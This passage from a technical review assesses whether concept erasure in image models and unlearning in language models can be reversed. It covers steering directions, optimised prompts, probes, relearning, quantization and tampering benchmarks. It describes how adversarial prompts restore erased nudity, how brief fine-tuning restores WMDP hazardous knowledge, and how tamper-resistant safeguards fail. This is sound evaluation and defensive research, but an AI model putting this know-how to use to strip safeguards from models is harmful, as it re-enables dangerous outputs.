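The same $v$ and strength $\alpha$ apply to every test prompt, at every step and at every position in the picture.

Any large disturbance might disrupt an edit enough for the erased concept to reappear. As a control, the researchers moved the same values to randomly chosen other features, which creates a disturbance of similar size unrelated to cats. They counted a combination as recovered only if the chosen direction beat the random one in a paired statistical test and by at least 20 percentage points. In a further comparison, they matched the size of the disturbance exactly and averaged over 16 random directions. The table gives average detector rates from that comparison.

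| Direction added | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random features | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Features for a different concept | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Selected features for the concept | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
| Average difference, without an autoencoder | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% |
| Unedited model, for comparison | 100% | 71% | 94% | 91% |

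Of the 67 combinations, 40 met the criterion for recovery. These were 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, and 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos. Seurat's was the only style recovered, but it was recovered with every method tested on it. Stormtroopers accounted for four of the nine recoveries among characters and logos. The total of 40 takes, for each combination, the better result from two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene. Used alone, the rules gave 22 and 37. Shi and colleagues had seen some test results before settling the design, and they call these results exploratory.

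A high detection rate doesn't always mean a good picture. Under one of the two rules, bicycles came back in 100% of images for all five methods tested, but the bicycle frames filled the picture. The prompts also asked for a person, but a detector found one in only 1% of these images, compared with at least 99% of the unedited model's images. For Seurat, what came back was mostly a surface of dots. When the researchers added "a pointillist painting" to the detector's list of labels, the success rate fell from 94% to 19% for ESD-x and from 78% to 22% for UCE.

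Shi and colleagues got weaker results from a stricter test, in which they rebuilt the audit for cats and UCE, fixed all settings in advance and used new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the chosen direction, none with a random direction and 21 with the unedited model. The gain of about 15 points was below their 20-point criterion and far below the 76% in the main experiment, which had left out units where the unedited model failed to draw a cat. The rate was higher with human raters, who found both the cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for the random direction and 16 of 20 for the unedited model. The cat result is therefore real but smaller than the main experiment suggested. A trial on a newer model, FLUX.1-schnell, was less clear. After erasure of English springer spaniels, the detector found the breed in 11 of 48 images with the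 chosen direction, 8 with a random direction and 6 with no direction.

### Finding the concept or supplying it

Shi and colleagues concede that both the autoencoder and the direction carry information about the target from the unedited model, so the edited model might be generating a cat from that information. Comparing the chosen direction with a random one can't rule this out. The random direction contains no information about cats, so the chosen direction should outperform it whether or not the edited model has kept any.

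In an early version of the audit, they added the cat direction while prompting an ESD-x model for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 of 40 without the direction, so the direction can produce cats when the prompt doesn't ask for them. In another case, they erased Monet with ESD-u and added the average difference between prompts with and without Monet's style. The detector recognised Monet in 88% of images, compared with 47% of the unedited model's. Erasing Monet can't strengthen the style in the model, so the detector was presumably responding to brushwork that the direction had added.

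But the direction is the same at every position in the picture, so it can't contain the layout of a cat. The edited model has to put the ears above the eyes, and it could do this using retained knowledge of cats or general knowledge of four-legged animals combined with a hint about fur and whiskers.

The same objection applies to learned embeddings, because *textual inversion*, which produces them, was invented to make a model draw a user's own objects from a few photographs. The search's failure on the model edited by gradient ascent doesn't settle the objection, because the editing damaged that model in general. The search might work much better on an undamaged model that was never trained on images of churches.

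How much of a picture a test can supply depends partly on the size of its input. A Stable Diffusion prompt holds about 75 word pieces, far too little to encode a picture. One learned embedding has 768 numbers, and the starting noise has 16,384, as many as the compressed picture. The objection that the test supplied the concept, rather than the model, is therefore weakest for optimised prompts and strongest for starting noise.

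In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tried to make tests based on starting noise fairer. They argued that a model has forgotten a concept only if no *likely* starting noise reproduces a good image of it. They ran pictures of six concepts backwards through models edited with nine methods to compute starting noise for each picture, and the models reproduced the pictures well from that noise. To judge likelihood, they measured how far the computed noise was from ordinary random noise and divided that distance by the one for everyday photographs of other things. A ratio far above 1 would mean that the erased concept had become unusually hard to reach. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many edited models had ratios close to the unedited model's.

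Their measure of likelihood has a gap, however. For random noise $z$ with $d=16{,}384$ independent components, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\frac d2\ln(2\pi)+\frac{\|z\|^2}{2}$$

which depends only on the length of $z$. Noise that contains the faint outline of a church scores the same as pure noise of equal length. A typical sample scores about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. One church picture led to noise that scored 23,050, roughly two standard deviations from typical, but this says nothing about whether the noise contained an outline.

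Rusanovsky and colleagues used three comparisons. The unedited model provides an upper limit. Photographs of other subjects show whether the edit made the erased concept harder to reconstruct than those subjects. The third comparison was a church picture cut into small patches and shuffled. Its noise scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations from typical, and the reconstruction was poor, so the procedure doesn't reproduce every image equally well. But a shuffled picture differs from all natural images, so this result doesn't show how the procedure would treat a normal picture of something the model had never seen.

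The comparison that would separate finding from supplying is the same test on a model that never trained on the concept but is otherwise normal. If $r$ is the recovery rate, the share of the concept that an edited model has kept is roughly

$$\frac{r_{\text{edited}}-r_{\text{never trained}}}{r_{\text{unedited}}-r_{\text{never trained}}}$$

UCE's rate with learned embeddings was 71.2%. If the same search reached 80% on the unedited model and 10% on a model that had never seen the concepts, UCE would have left about 87% of the model's knowledge of them in place. If the search instead reached 70% on the model that had never seen them, the figure would be about 12%, and the 71.2% would mostly reflect the power of the search. The same question arises for language models, where further training may reteach a fact rather than recover it.

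Most replicators can't afford to train a large image model from scratch for this purpose, but they could run smaller versions of the experiment. Cho and colleagues have already trained image models on data without Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso. A tester could run recovery tests on those models, provided that no earlier stage of their training included those painters. A tester could also invent an object, train one small model with images of it and one without, erase the object from the first model and test both.

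Some published claims can be judged without this comparison. The ESD paper claims that even a user with the weights can't circumvent the erasure. In tests by Weng and colleagues, optimised prompts brought the concept back in 66.7% of images. That result counts against the claim wherever the knowledge came from. Recovering a picture by converting it to noise and back should not count, because anyone who can do this already has the picture.

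UCE's developers claimed that it removes styles from the model's weights. Comparing the weights before and after editing helps test this claim without giving the model any input. Shi and colleagues found that UCE had changed 32 weight matrices, all in cross-attention. Anything the other weights stored about a style is therefore still there, though the comparison can't show how much that was.

In Lu and colleagues' tests, the evidence that a concept was removed is strongest for gradient ascent and STEREO, but models edited with these methods also need to be compared with one that never trained on the concept. Without that comparison, a tester can't tell whether a search for the concept failed because the concept is gone or because the edit damaged the model's ability to generate images.

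## Testing whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered from a language model

As with image models, testers have to establish whether a recovery test found knowledge still in the language model or supplied it. Comparing the model with one that never learned the facts is much easier than for image models, because researchers can use a small model and invented facts. Testers who can do more than prompt the model mostly read its activations, train it a little further, or round its weights.

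### Reading internal activations

After unlearning, a model may still compute the right answer in its middle layers but not output it. To check, a tester records the activations at one layer while the model processes a list of questions, then trains a *probe*, usually a linear classifier, to predict the correct answer from those activations. The test requires access to the model's internal state but does not change the model.

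A probe trained on an unlearned model's activations may learn the answers from its own training data instead of finding them in the activations. A linear classifier with $d$ inputs can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to $d+1$ points, unless the points line up in a special way. One layer of a typical 7-billion-weight model produces 4,096 activations per token, and WMDP's biology test has fewer than 1,300 questions, so a probe could fit every answer even if the activations were pure noise. Testers therefore have to score the probe on questions it wasn't trained on. Even then, it may rely on cues in the wording, such as a tendency for the right option to be the longest. Running the same probe on a model that never learned the facts measures the effect of such cues. Only a score above that model's is evidence that the activations still carry the answers, and it doesn't show that the model uses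 this information or that a user could extract it.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Che and colleagues suggesting that further training usually recovers at least as much unlearned knowledge as probes or prompts do.

### Relearning

In a relearning test, the tester briefly trains the unlearned model on text that does not contain the facts it was meant to unlearn, then asks it for those facts. The tester needs the model's weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune it. As a control, the tester gives the same training to a model that was never trained on the facts. If the unlearned model improves much more than the control, unlearning had not removed all of the information.

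Łucki and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind when they re-examined RMU in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). According to figures quoted by Feng, Xu and colleagues, the original model answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, while the RMU model answered 29.9% correctly before training on five examples from the retain set and 62.4% afterward. Training on these examples, which came from outside the forget set, restored 95% of the original accuracy above guessing.

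RMU steers the activations at only one layer, so a little training may undo the change while the later layers still hold the facts. This and Doshi and Stickland's result after training on general web text count against the claim that RMU resists attempts to recover the knowledge. Findings like these led to the view that unlearning is mostly shallow.

### Quantization

People who run language models on modest hardware often round the weights to save memory, so this test mimics ordinary use. The tester needs the weights but no data and no training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the rounding as

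$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum runs over a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 1.6, the 4-bit grid has a spacing of $1.6/8=0.2$. Suppose that unlearning moved one weight from 0.310 to 0.330. Dividing by 0.2 gives 1.55 and 1.65. Both round to 2, so both weights become 0.4, and the change disappears. With 8 bits the spacing is $1.6/128=0.0125$, the two weights become 0.3125 and 0.325, and most of the change survives.

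Unlearning usually changes a model only slightly because developers want to protect the rest of the model. The benchmark MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001 for unlearning, and the peak rate used to train Llama 3 8B was 30 times as high. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on two MUSE collections, BBC news and the Harry Potter novels. To protect the retain set, they combined each method with either ordinary training on that set or a KL term that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. The table shows how closely each model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale of 0 to 100.

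| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Share remaining at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 100% |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 6% |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 86% |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 73% |
| NPO, KL term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 80% |

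The last column applies the earlier formula for remaining knowledge to the 4-bit scores. This measure is stricter than the one in the paper's summary, which reports that methods with a protective term kept 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Those percentages appear to divide by the original model's score without first subtracting the score of a model trained without the novels. The finding still holds after this correction, with one exception in the table. For questions about the forgotten text, the corrected shares range from 61% to 96% across both collections.

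Rounding usually makes a model slightly worse, but here it improved performance on the retain set. For NPO with the KL term, the retain score on the news collection rose from 33.3 to 48.8, almost exactly the 48.2 of the rounded original. This is good evidence that rounding had largely undone the unlearning. (The paper's tables disagree about some full-precision scores. For NPO with the KL term, one gives 12.4 and another 22.6, but both are far below 70.9.)

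A change to a weight vanishes in rounding exactly when the old and new values round to the same grid point, as Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) state in *Forgetting Only What Matters*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues incorrectly write that a change must exceed the grid spacing to show up after rounding. On a grid with a spacing of 0.2, a move from 0.29 to 0.31 crosses the midpoint between 0.2 and 0.4, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.2. If weights lie evenly between grid points, a change of 0.02 survives in about a tenth of them and becomes ten times as large there, so rounding distorts a small update as well as hiding most of it.

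The obvious remedy is to make larger changes to fewer parts of the network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but trains only the parts most relevant to the forget set. With NPO and the KL term, it lowered the 4-bit score on the novels from 70.9 to 16.1, but the retain score fell from 50.4 to 34.9. Ranjan and colleagues instead select whole layers. On TOFU, their method's memorization score rose from 12.4 at full precision to 24.4 at 4 bits, while the score for SURE with NPO rose from 16.0 to 24.2. Their method therefore no longer forgot more than SURE at 4 bits, although it still scored slightly higher on the retain set (20.4 against 18.0).

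*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) retested six unlearning methods on MUSE after rounding the models' weights to 4 bits. It reports that all four of RMU's forget scores fell, by 2.7 to 11.2 points, while all four of SimNPO's rose, one of them by 71.3 points. But RMU had the highest or second-highest score on every measure before rounding, so there was less unlearning for rounding to undo.

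The finding that rounding can recover text unlearned with NPO belongs in the separate record because of how NPO's developers worded their claim. It may be the most important entry there for anyone who plans to release a model, because a user could bring the text back by accident.

### Recoverable or destructive

Zhang, Qian and colleagues argue in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* that existing methods either leave knowledge recoverable or damage the model. They tested six methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Their measure of how much a prompt word $x_i$ contributes to an answer $y$ is

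$$C(x_i,y)=LP(x,y)-LP(x\setminus x_i,\,y)$$

where $LP$ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with the full prompt in the first term and with $x_i$ deleted in the second. The words with the largest contributions are the keywords. For news questions that the unlearned models still answered correctly, the keywords were much the same as before unlearning in 69.6% of cases. For questions they now got wrong, the figure was 35.4%. This suggests that unlearning had disrupted the link between the keywords and the answer, though a wrong answer might shift the keywords whatever the cause.

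The researchers then added an instruction that emphasised the original keywords, without changing the model's weights. On average, this recovered about 50% of the supposedly forgotten answers for news, 31% for the Harry Potter novels and 54% for WMDP. Sampling several answers to the plain question recovered 34%, 15% and 31%, respectively.

The WMDP figure is hard to interpret because the test tries different combinations of keywords on questions with four options. If one success is enough, three independent guesses would succeed 58% of the time ($1-0.75^3$). The results for RMU are consistent with guessing, with 63.4% restored on WMDP but only 9.5% on news and 14.3% on the novels. News answers such as an exact pay rise are much harder to guess, so the 69% to 83% restored on news for both versions of NPO and for the task vector method is better evidence that knowledge remained. However, the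 samples may be small. For example, the task vector method's 66.7% and 83.3% match four and five successes out of six.

The researchers measured destruction by counting irrelevant or nonsensical answers at five points during training, which they ran slightly longer than usual. With NPO plus the KL term, the unlearned knowledge was recoverable early in training, and the method became destructive later. RMU did less damage, but further training did little to reduce its recovery rate. No method came close to combining low recovery with low destruction. The paper shows this trade-off for six methods under the settings tested, which does not prove that every method has it.

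### Does the test teach the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that many recovery tests cannot support the conclusions drawn from them. In their view, some tests put new information into the model, and others depend on accidental patterns in the data or on one answer format. As a result, evaluations can make unlearning look better or worse than it is.

Their clearest experiment uses Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per author, and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had no prior knowledge of these authors, so the gain must have come from the training, perhaps through practice with the format or patterns in how the options were written. A tester who saw the same gain in an unlearned model would have taken it for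 recovered knowledge. A replication should split the questions by author, since a model can otherwise use what it learns about an author from one question to answer another.

They raise a similar objection to prompt searches. Łucki and colleagues had optimised a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry

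$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500\text{ bits}$$

while listing the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about $1{,}300\times2\times0.55=1{,}430$ bits. The string therefore has room for the answers. But room is not enough, because the search used fewer than ten questions and never saw the other answers.

A second experiment supports the objection better. Feng, Xu and colleagues trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, used seven of the questions to optimise a string on that model, and then gave the string to the ordinary version of the model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Seven questions can't contain the answers to all the others, so the string may just have helped a small model choose among the options. Either way, the ordinary model gained about 14 points without having unlearned anything, so a tester has to subtract such gains from any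 apparent recovery.

Results also depend on how testers score the answer. With an optimised string, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when they scored the text of the answer. In relearning tests, letter accuracy returned to its original level, but text accuracy did not recover in the same way, least of all for NPO. Recovery was also faster when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data.

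They derive two principles from this. A test should add as little information to the model as possible (*minimal information injection*), and it should cover the ways people will use the model, including free-form answers (*downstream task awareness*). They recommend that testers state a limit on added information and report leakage for each answer format.

The researchers also recommend tests of memorization as a demanding way to check for retained knowledge. The *adversarial compression ratio* divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a five-token prompt produces a 100-token passage, the ratio is 20, and the prompt is too short to have contained the passage. Success is therefore strong evidence of retained knowledge, though failure proves little. This reasoning doesn't hold for short answers, because choosing one of four letters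 takes only two bits and a single token can carry about 15. When the researchers adapted the test to WMDP, they searched for a separate string for each question, and that string could easily have supplied the letter. The resulting success rates don't measure what the models knew, but the finding that the ranking of RMU and NPO changes with the answer format is still a useful warning.

The studies above meet these principles to different degrees. Quantization meets the first almost perfectly, because plain rounding uses no text. Two more elaborate rounding methods, which use general text to reduce rounding errors, gave similar results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested continuations and questions, and included a model trained without the forget set. Their study is therefore the strongest evidence here that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it.

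Łucki and colleagues' relearning result also holds up under the first principle. Five examples are unlikely to teach a model a thousand other answers, and Phi-1.5 was given at least 20 times as many examples. The second principle narrows the conclusion, since accuracy on letters shows that the RMU model could again pick the right option, not that it could explain the biology. Doshi and Stickland's training on web text needs the control more, because general text may contain some of the facts. The keyword test adds only words that are already in the question, but those words are chosen using the original model's correct answers. A comparison with a model that was never trained on the news articles would show how many answers came from repeated tries.

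### JensUn, a method said to last

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) present JensUn, an unlearning method whose results they call "almost irreversible". It trains the model to answer questions about the material to be forgotten with "No idea" and to keep its predictions on the retain set unchanged. Both objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this divergence has an upper limit.

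The divergence also makes training start gently. Let $q$ be the model's probability for the next token of the refusal. The total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is $2(1-q)$ with the KL divergence and

$$q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$$

with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. At $q=0.001$ these are 1.998 and 0.007. Under KL, the model therefore changes abruptly before the retain loss, which starts at zero, can hold anything in place.

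Singh and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars. They counted a fact as remembered if the model gave it in response to any of 15 paraphrases, whether or not the prompt included other solved questions. By this measure, Llama-3.2-3B knew 76% of the facts before unlearning. They then trained each unlearned model for 600 steps on either unrelated general knowledge or the retain set.

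| Method (unlearning steps) | Answer quality | Facts known after unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff (400) | 0.15 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL-Div (400) | 0.38 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU (400) | 0.36 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn (200) | 0.48 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn (400) | 0.53 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Answer quality is how often a judge model preferred the unlearned model's answers to the original model's, so 0.5 means no loss. The same relearning restored about two thirds of the original knowledge in the GradDiff and KL-Div models, which largely rules out the main concern about JensUn's negative result, that the relearning was too weak.

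The number of unlearning steps matters a great deal. After 200 steps, the paper's default, JensUn seemed to have forgotten all the facts, but training on the retain set brought back 23% of them, the same share that RMU recovered after 400 unlearning steps. JensUn withstood this training only when it had been unlearned for 400 steps. In a harder test, the researchers retrained JensUn on the forgotten questions for two of the five topics. It then answered 3 of the 60 questions on the other topics after 200 retraining steps and 9 after 1,000. Rounding the 400-step model's weights to 8 or 4 bits brought back none of the facts.

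These are the best results here for any method that also kept its answer quality, and they weaken the case that the dilemma is unavoidable, but they all come from the method's developers. The relearning tests used one learning rate for every method, and an independent tester should search for the setting that works best against JensUn. Multiple-choice questions would also help, because a model that has learned to say "No idea" may still pick the right option. JensUn did more damage to related knowledge on RWKU, a benchmark of facts about celebrities. It lowered accuracy on forget questions from 78.6% to 6.1%, but accuracy on related questions that the model should still have been able to answer fell from 60.8% to 42.4%.

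### Tamper-resistant training and its re-evaluation

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR, a method that simulates retraining by someone who has the weights and adjusts the model so that such attempts fail. The paper reports that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. It also reports that TAR models could still learn from harmless economics texts.

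*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) discusses TAR and other methods of this kind and, based on case studies, warns against relying on them too much in their current state. In the most systematic comparison, *TAMPERBENCH* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks after which the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached at least 0.74 under at least one attack.

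The worst score for the TAR model that its developers released was 0.12 lower than the 0.88 for the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. About 8 points of this 27-point gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Jang, Hossain and colleagues saw the same loss of general knowledge in their prompt tests. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, the average score under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not improve on two other models.

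TAMPERBENCH also tests a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After a version of TAR was tuned against this attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score for complying with harmful requests fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, every version tested still scored at least 0.82. TAR can therefore raise the effort an attacker needs, but its stronger claim does not hold up for refusals. TAR's claim about knowledge needs a separate test, because TAMPERBENCH measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it regains hazardous knowledge.

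The gap between developers' results and independent ones seems to be common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that developers often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best methods withstand only several hundred when other teams test them.

### Leaving the data out

The alternative to unlearning is to filter the unwanted data before training. Hossain and colleagues call such safeguards ignorance-based and leave them out of their experiments, but the comparison models in unlearning studies give some idea of what to expect. In the quantization study, the model trained without the novels had almost the same score before and after rounding (14.3 and 13.6), because rounding could not restore text that the model had never memorised.

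Filtering can fail because other sources may contain the same facts. On questions about the Harry Potter novels, the original model scored 59.4 and the model trained without them still scored 28.9. The second model's retain set included pages from a fan wiki, and the underlying Llama model's earlier training data may have included Harry Potter text. Stable Diffusion 2.0 similarly still generated nudity after training on filtered images. Filtering also comes too late when someone asks to have a fact removed after training.

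Someone can still teach a model the missing facts after its training data has been filtered. Measuring how many examples this takes gives relearning tests a baseline. If an unlearned model reaches a given accuracy after 20 examples and a filtered model takes 2,000, the unlearned model had kept much of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

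## Repeating the test on other models

Developers usually demonstrate a mitigation on one or two checkpoints but describe it as a method for image models or language models in general. To check the general claim, a replicator has to apply the method to another model and measure again.

### Why a method may not carry over

One obstacle is that text encoders differ between models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with OpenAI's CLIP, while version 2.1 uses OpenCLIP, which was trained separately and produces different embeddings for the same words. Stable Diffusion 3 and the newer FLUX family of image models use a language model, T5, alongside CLIP. If a method erases a concept by editing only CLIP, the concept's name can still reach the image network through T5.

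The image network may also be built differently. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embedding $c$, so UCE can solve for new matrices layer by layer. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have no separate cross-attention layers. They join the text and the half-finished picture into one sequence, and each layer updates both parts. After the first layer, the text part depends on the picture, so UCE's formula no longer has a fixed $c$.

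ESD, which fine-tunes the model to steer away from a concept, carries over more easily. The newer models predict a velocity $v$ instead of the noise $\epsilon$. If $\sigma$ is the share of noise in the half-finished image $x_\sigma$, then

$$x_\sigma=(1-\sigma)x_0+\sigma\epsilon,\qquad v=\epsilon-x_0$$

and therefore $\epsilon=x_\sigma+(1-\sigma)v$. For the same half-finished image, the guidance direction that ESD reverses is

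$$\epsilon_{\text{name}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}}=(1-\sigma)\,(v_{\text{name}}-v_{\text{empty}})$$

The direction is the same in both kinds of model, apart from a scaling factor. But a loss on velocities gives the noisiest steps more weight, so a learning rate chosen for one kind of model may be wrong for the other. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, so anyone applying it to a network without cross-attention has to choose which weights to train.

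Filtering a model's training data changes how much there is to erase. If a model rarely draws nudity before editing, a low rate afterward may have little to do with the method. Model size also affects the results, partly because the right settings depend on it. RMU, for example, pushes activations to a fixed length, and the right length differs between models and layers.

### Unchanged, retuned or redesigned

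A replicator can apply the method to the new model with the published settings, search for better settings, or rebuild part of the method. Replicators should state which they did, because a failure means something different in each case.

If the method fails on another model with its published settings, those settings don't generalize, though the idea behind the method may. If it still fails after a reasonable search for better settings, the evidence against the idea is much stronger. A search can also succeed by luck, so the replicator should choose the settings using some concepts and test them on others. Rebuilding part of the method creates a new method, and its results are only weak evidence about the original unless the original developers approve the changes.

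### How much rests on Stable Diffusion 1

Evidence from other image models is scarce. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the models that 22 earlier erasure methods cover, counting a model as covered if the original paper tested it or the official code supports it. Nineteen methods cover Stable Diffusion 1, and eight of those cover nothing else. Only five cover FLUX, and one covers Stable Diffusion 3.

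The independent checks described in earlier sections have the same gap, because the large tests with new prompts and nearly all the recovery tests used version 1.4 or 1.5. Their agreement shows how the methods behave on a model from 2022, but not whether the methods work on current models.

### From version 1.4 to version 2.1

AEGIS is an erasure method that trains a model against optimised prompts and also optimises the target that replaces the erased concept. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with earlier ones on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The table shows how often, in percent, optimised prompts brought the concept back, with version 1.4 first.

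| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.2 → 73.9 | 36 → 52 | 60 → 76 |
| RECE | 72.5 → 69.7 | 52 → 60 | 54 → 64 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.8 → 58.5 | 38 → 48 | 58 → 44 |
| AEGIS | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12 → 28 | 6 → 16 |

AEGIS remained the most resistant method on version 2.1, but the concept came back two to three times as often as on version 1.4. For nudity, the figures match 12 successes out of 142 prompts on version 1.4 and 38 on version 2.1, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The other two columns seem to be based on 50 prompts each, so their individual changes are less certain.

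The paper attributes AEGIS's decline to the new text encoder and training data, which it suggests make concepts harder to separate, but it does not test this. A simpler possibility is that the settings suited version 1.4 better, since the paper describes only one set. The paper also attributes small improvements on nudity by some of the weaker methods to the filtering of version 2.1's training data. That explanation is doubtful, because the unedited version 2.1 still produced nudity in 97.2% of cases when given the same kind of prompts. The paper also reports that every method became less robust for Van Gogh and churches, but AdvUnlearn's figure for churches improved by 14 points.

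### FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

The ranking of methods can reverse on a newer architecture. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, introduced HiRM, which retrains the first block of the CLIP text encoder. They compared it with older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev. The next table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found nudity, for one set of adversarial prompts and the ordinary I2P prompts. HiRM-R is the version that steers the concept towards random directions.

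| Method | Adversarial, SD 1.4 | Adversarial, FLUX | I2P, SD 1.4 | I2P, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95.8 | 88.4 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
| ESD | 79.0 | 41.1 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Concept ablation | 52.6 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| UCE | 6.3 | 65.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| HiRM-R | 0.0 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

On the adversarial prompts, UCE was the best of the three older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the worst on FLUX. The percentages are consistent with a set of 95 prompts, so UCE went from about 6 failures to 62. On the I2P prompts, UCE removed 95% of the unedited model's nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 27% on FLUX. All four methods still look fairly good on FLUX because the unedited model drew so little nudity.

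Lee and colleagues adapted the methods to FLUX in different ways. They transferred HiRM unchanged, replacing FLUX's CLIP encoder with the edited one. This left the T5 encoder unedited, which may explain why HiRM lost so much of its effect. For ESD and concept ablation, they followed EraseAnything, a method built for FLUX, in choosing which weights to train. They kept UCE's default settings, so its poor result may partly reflect the lack of tuning.

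*Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD and concept ablation on concepts other than nudity, using FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of FLUX. Guns, knives and drugs were still recognisable in 78% of images after ESD and 90% after concept ablation. For characters such as Batman, the figures were 81% and 11%, but removing characters with concept ablation raised FID from 40.4 to 96.5 (lower is better). Both methods reduced the rate for artists' styles to below 10%, though it was only 37% in the unedited model.

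Li, Liu and colleagues' method, CeFlune, has been tried on more architectures than any of the 22 earlier methods they list. To erase a concept, it retrains only the parts of the image network that respond differently to the concept's name than to an empty prompt. The *erasure rate* is the share of images in which a detector doesn't find the concept. Averaged over six concepts, it was 96.8% on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3, 93.2% on FLUX.1-dev, 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6% on Stable Diffusion XL.

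The concept still appeared in about a quarter of the images from Stable Diffusion XL. The two lowest rates come from the models whose image networks most resemble that of version 1.4, so architecture alone can't explain them. CeFlune's settings were almost the same on every model. The five-model comparison includes no other methods, so it can't show whether Stable Diffusion XL is hard for every method or only for CeFlune. It also gives no image-quality scores.

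Erasure rates from different models also start from different baselines. The team kept only prompts that reliably produced the concept on version 1.4, and the unedited Stable Diffusion 3 missed the concept in 31.4% of images anyway. If $E$ is the erasure rate, the share of the concept's appearances that an edit removed is

$$S=1-\frac{1-E_{\text{edited}}}{1-E_{\text{unedited}}}$$

The paper gives both rates for two of the models, along with CLIP scores for everyday captions. SalUn retrains the weights most sensitive to the concept, and ConceptPrune deletes selected weights.

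| Method | Erasure rate, SD 1.4 | Erasure rate, SD 3 | CLIP score, SD 1.4 | CLIP score, SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.2% | 31.4% | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| UCE | 68.7% | 35.1% | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| ESD | 86.0% | 95.8% | 25.0 | 21.4 |
| SalUn | 86.7% | 92.8% | 25.5 | 25.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 88.2% | 97.8% | 25.6 | 15.2 |
| CeFlune | 96.8% | 96.8% | 24.6 | 24.8 |

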